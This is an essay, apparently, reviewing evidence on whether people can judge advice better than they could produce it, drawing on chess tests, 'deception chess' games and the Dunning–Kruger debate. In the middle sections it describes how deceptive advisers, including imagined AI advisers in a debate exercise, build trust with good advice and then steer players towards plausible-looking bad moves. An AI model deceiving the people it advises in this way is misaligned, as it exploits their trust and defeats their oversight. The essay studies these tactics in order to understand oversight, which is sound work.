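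An experiment could combine the two designs by having each player search for a move in half the positions and choose between two candidate moves in the other half. Other players would get the halves swapped, so that every position was tested both ways but nobody saw it twice. An engine would grade each answer by how much it reduced the player's chances of winning. The experimenter could then use players' scores at finding moves to predict their scores at choosing, and compare the predictions with the actual scores.

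### The Amsterdam Chess Test

Psychologists have tested chess ability more formally with the five-part Amsterdam Chess Test, introduced in *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise* (van der Maas and Wagenmakers, 2005). The 259 players who took it at a Dutch tournament in 1998 had ratings from 1169 to 2629, according to ChessBase's *elo meter the test that calculates your elo*, which describes a later rating estimate based on the same problems.

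The core task of the test, "choose-a-move", measures how well players generate moves, despite its name. The player sees a position and has 30 seconds to find the best move for White, without a list of candidates. The public dataset, *Amsterdam Chess Test (ACT) data*, contains 40 of these problems: 20 on tactics, 10 on positional play and 10 on endgames.

In a second task, the player predicts each move of a real game, Liss against Hector (Copenhagen, 1986), and sees the actual move after each guess. This is closer to ordinary chess, where often no single move stands out, though a player can fail by finding a better move than the one played. The other parts test memory for positions, knowledge of chess principles through multiple-choice questions, and motivation.

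The cognitive scientist who writes as bjbalas (2024) reviews the results in *Science of Chess*. Scores on the test correlated with players' Elo ratings over a ten-year period centred on 1998, though the strength of the correlation varied considerably between parts of the test. The choose-a-move problems were especially effective for assessing a player's strength, and the memory tasks were less so. Van der Maas and Wagenmakers also found that scores tracked ratings more closely when they took response times into account, particularly on easy problems, where most players answer correctly and differ mainly in speed.

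They then used factor analysis, a method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well, to find how many underlying abilities were needed to explain the scores. A single factor accounted for the main tasks. When they analysed the smaller subscales separately, they found four factors, and interpreted the first as tactical and positional skill and the second as memory for chess.

The single factor across the main tasks can't show whether one ability lies behind both finding and judging moves, because none of the tasks required players to compare two supplied moves. The sample also covered a very wide range of playing strength. A player rated 2600 is better than one rated 1200 at almost anything to do with chess, and this alone produces strong correlations between different skills. Those skills could still be much less correlated among players of similar strength.

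The wide range does mean that a test would take much less work to design. Because scores for finding the best move follow ratings so closely, a researcher could use the existing problems to measure how well players generate moves. The researcher would then only need to write a matching set for judging, in which the player sees the best move and a plausible mistake.

### One move or a whole game

The difference between a good adviser and a better one may hardly show in any single move of a game. Muireall, a commenter in an online discussion, proposed an experiment to test how much of this difference people can see. A player first records a rating playing with help from an engine near his own level, then repeats this with a series of stronger engines. Next he gets suggestions from two of the engines at once, without knowing which is which. In one version he sees only their preferred moves and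 evaluations. In another he can follow their analysis, and in a third he may use the engines however he likes, even playing them against each other.

The player's rating with the pair of engines should fall between his ratings with each engine alone. If he can tell which engine's advice is better, his rating with the pair will be close to his rating with the stronger engine. This applies the random-pick idea to whole games, and it could show whether people find it easier to distinguish an 1800 engine from a 2100 one than a 2700 from a 3300. Muireall also wondered whether a player might choose the weaker engine's advice because that engine is closer to his level and its advice matches his own judgment more often.

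A rough estimate suggests that judging advice one could not have produced could be very hard. Chess ratings run from about 800 to 3500, and a gap of 300 points is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well from a game, since the stronger should score about 85%. That makes about ten distinguishable levels. Suppose a game consists of 30 separate contests, one per move, whose results add up. Over 30 moves, the stronger player's advantage grows 30 times, but the random variation grows only √30 times, or about 5.5, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Skill is therefore about 5.5 times easier to see in a game than in a move, so a single move would distinguish only about 10/5.5, or 1.8, levels.

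On this estimate, someone who looks at only one move can distinguish fewer than two levels of skill across the whole range from a beginner to the best engine. An engine rated 300 points higher than another would have the better move only 57% to 58% of the time. Even a judge who could grade every pair of moves perfectly would need to compare the two engines' suggestions in about 30 positions to be 85% sure which engine was stronger.

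Muireall contrasted this with games decided by rare blunders. In such games, two advisers' moves are usually equally good, so a judge can't tell them apart. At a few critical moments, one adviser makes a serious mistake, and the difference is nearly as visible in that one move as in the whole game.

Guessing also affects results differently in the two kinds of game. If results come from many small gains, a player who picks randomly between two engines should score about halfway between them. But if the weaker engine would lose the game at any of three critical moments, a random picker avoids all three mistakes in only one game in eight, so his results will be close to the weaker engine's. Averaging the two engines' ratings would then give the wrong baseline.

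Real chess has some of both features. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (Barthelemy, 2023) measured how much higher Stockfish rated the best move than the second best in about 100 human games and 100 engine games, excluding exchanges of pieces. Most gaps were small, typically around 10 centipawns, but large ones were far more common than a bell curve would predict. They followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.8. Where that law holds, gaps above 100 centipawns are about one-sixth as frequent as gaps above 10.

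In the 2023 world championship match, Ding Liren reached such a position against Ian Nepomniachtchi on his 13th move. Stockfish rated the best move at +19 centipawns and the second best at −58. Ding played neither, choosing a pawn move rated at −65. By the Lichess conversion, this lowered his chance of winning from about 52% to 44%.

Barthelemy calls positions with a large gap tipping points and thinks they largely determine who wins. The distribution of gaps only partly supports this, because a large gap gives players a chance to go wrong, but they often find the right move. Chacoma and Billoni found that winners played the best move more often than losers both at tipping points and in general, so ordinary moves may also affect who wins.

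The mixture makes the choice of positions important when testing judgement. A random sample will consist mostly of positions where either suggestion would do, and an adviser who is sound in all of them may still fail at the next tipping point. Training apps select positions where the move matters, which gives clearer results for those positions but exaggerates how often good judgement changes a game. The stage of the game also matters, since the average gap in championship games rose steadily over the first 40 half-moves.

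Muireall's experiment would have other problems too. Strong players draw more often, which can hide a real difference between advisers, and weakened engines make mistakes that people of the same rating would not make. Muireall was not keen to run it, and doubted that any result would change anyone's mind about more important questions.

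## What happens when chess players choose between advisers?

In late 2023, members of an online forum played two games of what they called deception chess. In each game, a weak player took advice from three stronger players while facing a chess program. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the weak player to lose. The organiser hoped to learn how people might cope with advice from AI systems that know more than they do and may be lying.

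### A win with the wrong adviser

Alex, whose win the first section described, played the first game. After every move he sent his advisers a picture of the board, and the four of them discussed the position by text, for about two and a half hours in all. He won, but he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

That liar, a player called Aphyer, had planned to be almost entirely honest until Alex trusted him, then betray him. By his account in *Deception Chess*, he did win Alex's trust. Once, when the other two advisers recommended a move, Aphyer remarked that he might play a different one, and Alex played it without further discussion. But the program they were playing against was weaker than Aphyer had expected. It gave away pawns early and collapsed after move 25, before Aphyer could do any real damage. Alex's mistake about Aphyer did him no harm because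 Aphyer's advice had mostly been good.

Aphyer did try to mislead Alex at move 21. The honest adviser wanted Alex to advance his queen into the centre, and Adam, the other liar, seemed to agree. Aphyer also thought this was clearly the best move, so he pretended to worry that the queen might get trapped and suggested that the honest adviser was plotting against Alex. Alex chose a more cautious queen move. After the game, an engine showed that Black's bishop could have trapped the queen by reaching the square behind it, so Aphyer's lie had steered Alex away from a move that might have lost the game.

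An experimenter who graded only Alex's moves would count this as good judgement, but it is hard to say what Alex was judging. The organiser says Alex trusted Aphyer. Alex says he avoided positions that looked risky, and gives this one as an example. If he was trusting Aphyer, he was right only because a liar had made a mistake. If he was instead avoiding risk, his rule worked, even though nobody in the discussion had found how Black could trap the queen.

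The honest adviser had recommended the blunder, so Alex could have identified him correctly and still blundered by following his advice. At other times the honest adviser was right but could not persuade anyone. At move 30 he proposed a pawn sacrifice that he thought led to a simple winning endgame. The others found the sacrifice suspicious, and Alex played something else. Afterwards the honest adviser wondered whether he should have kept quiet about good moves that looked suspicious.

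Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues anticipated both advisers' difficulties in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020). They proposed training some chess programs to give advice that helps a player win and others to give advice that makes him lose, then pairing each player with one program without telling him which kind it was. A deceptive adviser can't recommend obviously bad moves, because the player would stop listening, so it needs moves that look good and fail only later. If it gives good advice to win trust, the player may reach a position he can win without help, which is roughly what happened to Aphyer. An honest adviser may have to avoid the best move when it looks strange to a human. It also can't prove its honesty by what it says, since a deceptive adviser can say the same things.

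### A loss with the liars identified

Max, who played the second game, was new to chess. His opponent was a program with an official rating of 1400, which the organiser thought was inflated, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on the same website. Conor was the honest adviser, and Blake and Henri were the liars. Max was unsure of chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers had suggested.

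At move 22, Max could capture a rook in the corner with his knight, and Blake urged him to do it. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short, and Max took the rook at once. White then captured his queen and went on to win. Max could have foreseen this capture by checking what White could take next. He could also have exchanged queens first and captured the rook a move later.

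Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but when the organiser told him, he picked Henri as the second with 90% confidence and was right again. It isn't clear how sure he had been about Blake at move 22. He gave his opinion only after he had lost his queen by following Blake's advice, when it was much easier to see that Blake was lying.

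Alex chose good moves even though he trusted a liar, while Max identified both liars but lost by following one of them. Knowing that an adviser is a liar is not enough to judge a particular move. Early in the game, Blake gave Max good advice by encouraging him to capture a pawn that White had given away by mistake. Max would have missed that pawn if he had rejected everything Blake said. A liar who knew that a player rejected all his advice could also recommend the best move to stop the player from choosing it. Max still had to judge the rook capture for himself, and he did so in a hurry.

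The organiser worried that the liars had done better in the second game because the gap in skill was wider. Conor could not take Max through lines longer than a move or two, so all three advisers relied on general strategic ideas, and Conor found it harder to show why his were better than the liars'. This is a plausible problem for an honest adviser, but it doesn't explain the blunder, which Conor could have refuted by pointing to one capture.

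Two games can't show how often either pattern occurs. Both opponents were weak, and the liars had done little harm by the time the first game was decided. In the second, the effect of deception is hard to separate from the effects of Max's inexperience and shortage of time. The organiser saw the confusion over notation and the short time limit as flaws in the test. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who need advice are often confused and rushed, and that good advisers should anticipate this. Another replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. Games with only honest advisers could have tested that, but the organiser ran no more games after these two.

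Players can also learn about their advisers from the results of earlier advice. When Alex reached a bad position after move 17, he noted who had recommended the move. Someone deciding whether to accept a surgeon's plan usually has no such record, so a test with only one decision is closer to that situation.

### A liar who answered every question

Richard Willis set such a test in a written exercise called *AI debate*. He made up two pairs of AI advisers, each with one honest and one deceptive member, and wrote all their advice himself. Each pair disagreed about the next move in a chess position. In the first position, readers could only study a fixed exchange of arguments. In the second, they could question both advisers for as long as they liked.

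A reader who gave his rating as about 1450 questioned the second pair at length. He was playing White and had to decide how far to advance a pawn at the edge of the board. The honest adviser recommended one square, which protected the neighbouring pawn, and the deceptive adviser recommended two, to prepare an attack.

The reader asked the deceptive adviser what would happen if Black replied by moving a knight to the centre or by taking the advanced pawn with the queen. He asked the honest adviser for an opinion of a position that could arise after the knight move. He also bluffed that he had lost faith in both advisers and asked them to choose quickly between two other moves, to see whether their answers would differ. They gave much the same lines. He trusted the deceptive adviser with 75% confidence and advanced the pawn two squares.

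An engine rated the one-square move at +2 pawns for White and the two-square move at −2. His choice lowered his winning chances from about 68% to 32% by the Lichess formula. A random pick between the two moves would have lowered them half as much on average. He later decided that his questioning had not justified 75%.

He had never questioned the first claim the deceptive adviser made. Advancing the pawn two squares leaves the neighbouring pawn unprotected, so Black's obvious reply is to take it. The deceptive adviser ruled this out with a line of play:

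1. Black takes the pawn.
2. White's bishop gives check next to Black's king, which moves into the corner.
3. White's knight gives check, and the king takes the bishop.
4. The knight takes a rook, giving check again, and the king steps back.
5. The knight takes a bishop.

The deceptive adviser stopped there and said that White was "up the exchange", which means having a rook for a knight or bishop. The count was correct, since White has a rook against a knight and a pawn once Black recaptures the knight. But the adviser left out that Black is winning anyway.

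The honest adviser had already given the reader a strong hint about this. It had replied to the bluff by describing the same sequence after a different first move by White, continuing it to the recapture, and saying that Black would be slightly better. The position was blocked, so White's rooks would have little to do and Black's knight would be very strong. The reader didn't apply this to the move he was considering or ask the honest adviser whether Black could take the pawn.

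The honest adviser's truthful answers helped convince him that the wrong move was right. He had shown it the position after Black's knight move, and it correctly told him that White stood well there. But as with the quiet bishop retreat in the second section, White needed a good answer to every reply, and he had checked the wrong reply.

Willis thought one more question to the honest adviser would have revealed the disagreement, though the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe. The reader doubted he could have decided correctly. Even when he looked at the engine's analysis six moves deep, he couldn't see why Black was winning. He could follow every capture in the liar's line but couldn't judge the position at the end.

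Several readers also tried the first position, where the honest adviser recommended a quiet queen move and the deceptive one an immediate exchange of queens. Three of them, rated about 2100, 1900 and 1450 on different scales, preferred the exchange. A reader rated about 1400 leaned towards the honest adviser in both positions. He distrusted the other two because they proposed drastic changes without going through all the opponent's replies. Another reader guessed the right move with 60% confidence because it looked like something an engine would find, while the exchange looked more human. These choices show little about judgement, since Willis conceded that the two moves differed little in strength.

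The player rated 1450 trusted the honest adviser at first, but began to doubt it when he noticed that it had overlooked a strong bishop move. An engine later confirmed that the bishop move was best, so the flaw he found was real, but he took it as a sign of dishonesty and sided with the liar.

### When following blindly pays

A player who can't judge advice may still do better by following it. Miller and colleagues give the example of a prize behind one of N doors. The player doesn't know where it is, but an adviser does, and the adviser may be friendly or deceptive. A guess finds the prize with probability 1/N, while following the adviser finds it whenever the adviser is friendly. With ten doors, the player should follow any adviser who has more than a 10% chance of being friendly.

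The same reasoning works for chess. Let *w* be the player's winning chance with his own move, *f* his chance with a friendly adviser's move, and *d* his chance with a deceptive adviser's move. If the adviser is friendly with probability *p*, following blindly gives an average chance of pf + (1 − p)d. This is better than *w* when

p > (w − d) / (f − d)

Suppose a player has a 50% chance of winning with his own move, 60% with a friendly adviser's and 20% with a deceptive one's. Following the advice gains him 10 percentage points if the adviser is friendly and loses him 30 if not, so he should follow blindly only if the adviser is more than 75% likely to be friendly (30/40). If he is nearly lost and the chances are 5%, 15% and 0%, that threshold falls to about 33%. Miller and colleagues likewise note that a player in a hopeless position may sensibly follow an adviser who is probably lying.

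A player can follow advice without judging it, so Miller and colleagues want deceptive advisers to be common enough that ignoring all advice works better than following all of it. A player who still gained from the advice would have to be telling some of the good from the bad. The researchers also suggest that the player choose a move before hearing the advice, and then be allowed only to keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposes. This would show how the advice changed the player's choice.

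### Tournament players with a strong and a weak adviser

In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) also had players answer before seeing any advice. They tested 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon. Both advisers were honest, but one was much better than the other.

The players evaluated 20 positions from real games. For each, they said which side was ahead and whether its advantage was worth 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. An engine supplied the correct answers. The players had eight minutes for the first ten positions, then saw one adviser's answers and had four minutes to revise their own. They did the same with the other ten positions and the other adviser. The researchers drew one of each player's answers at random and paid $10 if it was correct.

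The strong adviser, an International Master (the title just below grandmaster) with a rating of 2335, was right in 75% of the positions. The weak adviser, an unrated casual player, was right in 15%, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers told 54 of the players which adviser's answers they were seeing, and told the other 48 that it was equally likely to be either.

Before seeing advice, players in the top half by rating got 41.8% of the positions right, and those in the bottom half, most of whom had no official rating, got 31.2%. On the positions where the strong adviser gave his opinion, the top half improved from 41.2% to 50.8% and the bottom half from 32.9% to 42.5%, a gain of 9.6 percentage points for each group. Both groups could have reached 75% by copying all his answers, so the higher-rated players achieved about 28% of the possible gain and the lower-rated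 players about 23%.

Both groups would also have done better by tossing a coin to choose between their first answer and the strong adviser's, which would have given scores of about 58% and 54%. Scores fell by three to four points after the weak adviser's advice, though drops of that size could easily be due to chance.

When their first answer differed from the adviser's, players switched to the adviser's answer at these rates:

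| What players knew about the adviser | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| Weak | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Equally likely to be either | 27.3% | 15.3% |

Players clearly used what they knew about the adviser, but not enough. Some moved closer to the strong adviser's answer without adopting it, including 12.3% of the lower-rated players. But about half of the answers stayed the same even when a player rated 2335 disagreed.

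When players didn't know whose advice they were seeing, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. In their regression, these players kept their own answers 1.9 percentage points less often with the strong adviser than with the weak one (standard error 3.4 points). That result is consistent with a true difference of up to about nine points, so the players may have had a modest ability that the experiment was too small to detect.

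The comparison may also understate this ability because it includes positions where the player and the adviser already agreed. Players almost always kept their answers in those cases, and among players who knew their adviser, the strong adviser agreed with them more often. This would lead players to keep more answers with the strong adviser even if they were somewhat more willing to switch when he disagreed.

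The unknown adviser was worth copying on average. Half of the answers came from someone who was right 75% of the time and half from someone who was right 15% of the time, so always following gives

0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 15% = 45%

This is better than the average player in either half managed alone. By the formula above, a player with the higher-rated group's average score should follow the advice if the chance of having the strong adviser is more than about 45%. For a player with the lower-rated group's average, the threshold is 27%. The actual chance was 50%, so copying was slightly better for the higher-rated players and clearly better for the lower-rated ones. Players who knew only that they might have either adviser got about 37% of their answers right.

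The players could not have done this calculation, because they didn't know the advisers' success rates or their own. But they knew that one possible adviser had a higher rating than anyone taking part. They probably didn't expect the other to do worse than chance. If so, they had even more reason to value the unknown adviser.

Bouacida and colleagues also estimated how well the players would have done with strong advice if they could always tell whether their own answer or the adviser's was right. The higher-rated group would have scored about 84% and the lower-rated group about 81%. Their actual scores were far lower, which seems to be strong evidence against the idea that people recognise a good answer when they see one.

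But the task gave them little chance to do so. All four possible answers were on the sheet from the start, so the adviser never supplied one the player hadn't considered, and the advisers gave no reasons. To check an answer such as "White is ahead by 0.7 pawns", a player had to evaluate the position again, so judging the advice was about as hard as producing it. This is different from seeing a queen sacrifice for the first time and working out why it wins. The experiment mainly shows how players weigh a stronger player's verdict against their own. It leaves open how well they would judge a new move with an explanation. Nobody seems to have published a replication, or a version in which players choose between moves.

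### Good advice that people ignore

People also make too little use of advice in other settings. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people estimated a quantity, received advice and revised their estimates. They usually moved towards the advice but stayed too close to their first estimates.

The players in Lebanon did the same, possibly because they overrated their own answers, became attached to them after working them out, or preferred to decide for themselves. The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons mattered. Not knowing their general level of play is a less likely explanation, since many had official ratings.

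The researchers tried to test one of these reasons with a questionnaire on how much people like to be in control. A working paper version, *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (2024), reported that players who liked control more were more likely to keep their answers. The published version reports no evidence of this. The estimated effect is 0.036 in both versions, but the standard error rose from 0.020 to 0.036. The later analysis accounts for the fact that answers from the same player are related, which matters when the researchers have only one measure of each player's wish for control.

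*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) compared how beginners and experienced players used an AI adviser called PHOLUS in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate alliances and then all move at once. Beginners accepted 32.6% of its suggested moves, while experienced players accepted only 6.4%. Players who received suggested moves tended to score slightly higher. The beginners' plans matched the suggestions less closely at the end of a turn than at the start, so they weren't copying blindly.

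Players are sometimes right to reject most advice. An experienced Diplomacy player may have good reasons to reject most suggestions, and a player in Lebanon who knew that his adviser was an unrated amateur was right to ignore him. In deception chess, reluctance to follow strong recommendations is a reasonable defence against liars. The same reluctance hurts players when the adviser is honest and much stronger, and in Lebanon it hurt the lower-rated players most because they had the most to gain.

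Researchers can also overestimate the value of advice if they assume that people will take it. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) tested a way of choosing chess advice that considers how the player is likely to continue. When the number of recommendations was limited, this method helped players more than recommending the objectively best moves did, particularly low- and mid-skilled players. But the researchers assumed that players would follow every recommendation exactly. When players in Lebanon disagreed with an adviser they knew to be strong, they adopted his answer only about 40% of the time.

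## Does someone who cannot do a task also judge it badly?

The lower-rated tournament players in Lebanon had the most to gain from a strong adviser. But if people who do a task badly also judge it badly, those who most need advice are the least able to tell whether it is good. The best-known argument that poor performers are poor judges is in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, by the psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999). They claim that in many fields, producing a right answer takes the same skills as recognising one, whether the answer is one's own or someone else's. A person who doesn't know that "between you and I" is wrong will write it himself and won't notice it in a friend's letter.

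Kruger and Dunning also concluded that poor performers overestimate themselves because they can't see their own mistakes. This became famous as the Dunning–Kruger effect, and most of the later dispute is about it. Their first claim, that people who do a task badly also judge it badly, matters more to someone taking advice, who has to judge another person's answer.

### Grading other people's grammar

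Kruger and Dunning tested the first claim directly. They gave 84 students at Cornell University a grammar test of 20 questions. Each question underlined part of a sentence, and the student decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Four to six weeks later, the weakest and strongest quarters of the group came back to grade five tests that other students had taken, estimating how many answers were right on each. They then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated what percentage of their classmates they had beaten.

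| | Weakest quarter (17 students) | Strongest quarter (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between their grades and the real scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Average error per test | 3.5 questions | 1.8 questions |
| Own percentile, estimated before grading | 61 | 70 |
| Own percentile, estimated after grading | 65 | 80 |
| Own percentile, actual | 10 | 89 |

The strong students raised their estimates after grading their classmates' tests. Kruger and Dunning think they had assumed that everyone found the questions as easy as they did, and learned otherwise from the mistakes they saw. The weak students had just read several tests better than their own but did not lower their estimates, apparently because they could not tell that those tests were better.

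The weak graders still had some ability to grade, since their grades rose with the real scores. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because it comes from 36 people who graded five tests each and only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A more important limit is that the grammar test supplied the answers to choose from, so nobody had to write a sentence. Likewise, in the paper's other studies, students rated jokes without writing any and picked cards in a logic puzzle. So the experiment shows that people who choose badly for themselves also grade other people's choices badly, but not that someone who writes badly can't recognise good writing.

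The result makes sense if graders used their own answers as the key. The weak students had averaged 9.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 16.4 for the strong students. The weak students' key would therefore have been wrong on more than half the questions, and they would have marked down classmates who knew better. A grader who has the wrong rule of grammar can't discover the mistake by rereading the sentence, whereas someone checking a factorisation can multiply the factors.

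### Ten minutes of logic

If judging depends on the skill itself, then teaching the skill should improve judgement. Kruger and Dunning tested this with 140 students and ten logic problems of a type devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. In one, the student sees four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and is told the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only a card with a vowel and an even number would break the rule. Many people turn over the 7, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

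The weakest quarter of the students solved 0.3 of ten problems on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students, picked at random, then spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught them how to solve such problems, while the others did an unrelated task. Afterwards, everyone marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Among the weakest quarter, those who had read the packet marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for the others. The trained students in this quarter now thought they had solved only one problem, while the untrained ones raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

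This is better evidence than the grading study that knowledge of the task improves judgement, because the students were randomly assigned to the training. However, the score of 9.3 is hard to interpret because these students had got almost everything wrong. Anyone who lost heart and marked every answer wrong would have scored about 9.7. A test with more right answers would have shown whether the trained students could tell right answers from wrong ones.

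The training study also suggests that advisers can help clients judge advice. Weak judges learned what they lacked in only ten minutes, because a single method solved all the problems. An adviser could explain such a method to a client. But ten minutes would not be enough to teach a club chess player to evaluate a quiet bishop retreat.

### Missed words and missed flaws

People have particular trouble noticing what is absent. Deanna Caputo and Dunning studied this in 2005 with Boggle, a game in which players look for words in a four-by-four grid of letters (described in Dunning, *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, 2011). Participants spent three minutes on each of three grids and then rated how well they had done. Some participants' grids contained many more words than others'.

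On average, participants thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154. Their guesses were unrelated to the true number. Participants who had found more words rated themselves higher, but the number they had missed did not affect their ratings. Once the researchers told them how many they had missed, they took that number into account and lowered their ratings. In a follow-up, people also bet less money on beating another student after learning what they had overlooked.

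Boggle has the same asymmetry as the problems in the second section. Most readers of English can confirm the word "knife" as soon as someone traces it through the grid. But to judge whether a list of words is complete, they would have to do the original task and search the grid for words themselves.

Caputo and Dunning found the same thing when people judged others' work. They asked psychology graduate students to criticise the methods of four studies, and varied how many flaws each contained. The students' ratings of their own performance did not account for the flaws they had missed. When they learned about these flaws, they lowered their opinion of their skills, except those they used in their own research. Similarly, someone who vets a plan may feel that he has checked it thoroughly because he found two problems and dealt with both, and he would feel the same if there were ten.

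### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

Critics have argued that the pattern of overestimation among weak performers could arise even if they had no special lack of insight. One objection concerns regression to the mean. Suppose a student who usually gets 12 questions right out of 20 has a bad day and gets 9, but guesses that she got 12. Her bad luck puts her in the weakest group and also makes her look overconfident. A researcher who selects the lowest scorers will collect many people like her. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) adds that someone at the very bottom of the scale has almost no room to underestimate himself.

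Another objection, known as "noise plus bias", is that people in general have little idea how they rank and tend to guess that they are above average. If everybody guesses the 65th percentile, a student at the 12th is wrong by 53 points and a student at the 88th by only 23, although neither knows more about their own rank. Burson, Larrick and Klayman argued in 2006 that on tasks that seem hard, everyone would guess low and the best performers would be the most mistaken. Their experiments largely supported this.

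Dunning replies that correcting for luck in the test scores barely changes the overestimation. He thinks Burson and colleagues used trivia questions that people could tell they couldn't answer, whereas his effect needs tasks where a wrong answer seems reasonable. In *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware*, Dunning, Banner and colleagues (2006) also found that poor performers lacked insight into their performance even when they had an incentive to be accurate. In one study, nobody earned the $100 offered for estimating their score exactly.

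He also points out that weak performers overestimate how many questions they got right, which doesn't require them to know how others did. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can also make a flattering guess about a raw score. On a 20-question logic test in the 1999 paper, the weakest quarter thought they had 14.2 right on average, and the strongest quarter thought they had 14.0. The real averages were 9.6 and 16.9. The critics would expect the two groups' estimates to be this close.

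The most careful test so far supports the critics on overestimation. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) asked 151 students and graduates to choose between two solutions to each of a series of visual puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers measured skill on one set of puzzles and overestimation on another, so that the same bad luck could not affect both. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.66 between this ability and success at the puzzles. But when the researchers modelled the causes of the overestimation, the low scores themselves accounted for nearly all of it.

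They also found no sign that weak performers made poorer use of the information they had. Weak performers were somewhat less confident, as they should have been. These performers judged their answers less well because they had less information.

These objections weaken the grading result much less. If some students landed in the weakest quarter through bad luck, they would have graded better than the rest of that quarter, narrowing the gap between the groups. A general tendency to guess high would raise all of a grader's marks and leave the correlations unchanged, though it could inflate the average errors. The finding about who revised their self-assessment is more vulnerable to them because it relies on percentile guesses. So the evidence that weak performers judge answers worse has withstood these objections better than the explanation of why they think well of themselves.

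### Where the abilities separate

Kruger and Dunning acknowledge that people can sometimes judge a task well without being able to do it. They mention basketball coaches who understand the game very well but can't dunk, and art appraisers who can evaluate fine calligraphy but lack the steady hand to produce it. Doing these tasks requires something beyond the knowledge needed to judge them.

Chess and mathematics don't require a steady hand, but someone who judges well could still fail at them because their search doesn't reach the answer. A word puzzle that Bowers and colleagues used in 1990 suggests that people can sometimes tell that an answer exists before they find it. Participants see three words and decide whether a fourth word is associated with all of them. *Personality, Stress, and Intuition* gives the example of *goat*, *pass* and *green*, which all go with *mountain*. No word connects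 *spoon*, *lion* and *ticket*. Bowers and colleagues found that people could distinguish the two kinds of triad better than chance even when they couldn't name the fourth word.

A later brain-imaging study, *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, shows how faint this sense is. Participants said at once that they knew the linking word for 31% of the connected triads, and judged another 43% to be connected without knowing the word. They therefore judged 43 of every 69 connected triads whose word they did not claim to know, or about 62%, to be connected. They also judged 49% of the unconnected triads to be connected. By the signal-detection model in the third section, someone this sensitive would pick the connected triad out of a pair about 60% of the time.

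The hunch may not be a separate ability. According to *Intuition and Insight*, a review, intuition researchers see it as an early stage of finding the answer, when associations are building up but have not yet reached awareness. Insight researchers treat the first impression as an obstacle for the solver to overcome. On either view, a hunch about *goat*, *pass* and *green* is much weaker than the confirmation that comes when someone supplies *mountain*. Advice is valuable because of that confirmation, which anyone who knows the phrases can make.

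People can also be good at producing ideas and poor at choosing among them. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity Is Not Enough*, compared groups that brainstormed together with the same number of people working separately. The people working separately produced more ideas, and more original ones, but the ideas selected were no better. The selected ideas were not clearly better than the average idea produced in either case, so by the formula in the third section the selectors contributed about zero. The standard for a good choice is less secure here than an engine's evaluation, because a group may prefer a dull idea it can carry out to an original one it can't.

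### Higher scores, similar rankings

For decades, schools have compared choosing an answer with producing one, since they set both multiple-choice and written-answer questions. Students usually score higher on multiple choice. Trinity College London's *Comparing multiple-choice and open-ended items in listening tests* reports this for language learners, though the size of the effect was unpredictable.

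Giving students multiple-choice options can raise their marks without changing which students do best. Suppose one student knows 40 answers out of 100 and another knows 80, and both guess the rest from four options. The first will get about 55 right and the second about 85. The weaker student gains more, but the order is the same, and across a whole class the marks with and without the options would be almost perfectly correlated.

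Real tests often come close to this. *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (Rodriguez, 2003) reviewed 67 studies. When the questions were worded identically in both formats, the correlation between the scores approached 1 after correction for measurement error. It was lower when the questions differed, particularly when the written answers were essays.

A student may recognise many answers that he couldn't have produced, as people who take advice believe, but someone who is better at producing answers will usually recognise more. The first claim compares how well one person does two tasks, while the second compares how well different people judge. A homeowner can be right that he judges plans for a damp wall better than he could draw them up, and still be a much worse judge than a builder.

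The correlation has mostly been found in questions with short answers, whereas advice is often a long plan or argument. *Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* used several years of results from introductory economics courses. Students who did better on written answers than their multiple-choice marks predicted also tended to do better in a later exam in the same course and in other courses, so the written answers measured something that the multiple-choice questions did not. Examiners also write wrong options to test knowledge, whereas a deceptive adviser would work harder to make wrong advice look right.

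### Which flaws need which skill

The same person can be much better at noticing some kinds of flaw than others. Dunning describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves with an instructor. The students noticed 92% of the errors with gloves that the instructors saw, but only 24% of those with cleaning solutions and 15% of those with swabs. They could safely have checked a colleague's use of gloves, but would have approved a lot of bad work with swabs. An overall *detection rate*, the probability that a judge notices a flaw when there is one, would hide this difference.

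To spot a flaw where one visible step breaks a rule, a judge needs to know the rule, but doesn't need the dexterity to dress a wound or the patience to search for a solution. People can sometimes learn such a rule quickly, as they did from Kruger and Dunning's logic training packet.

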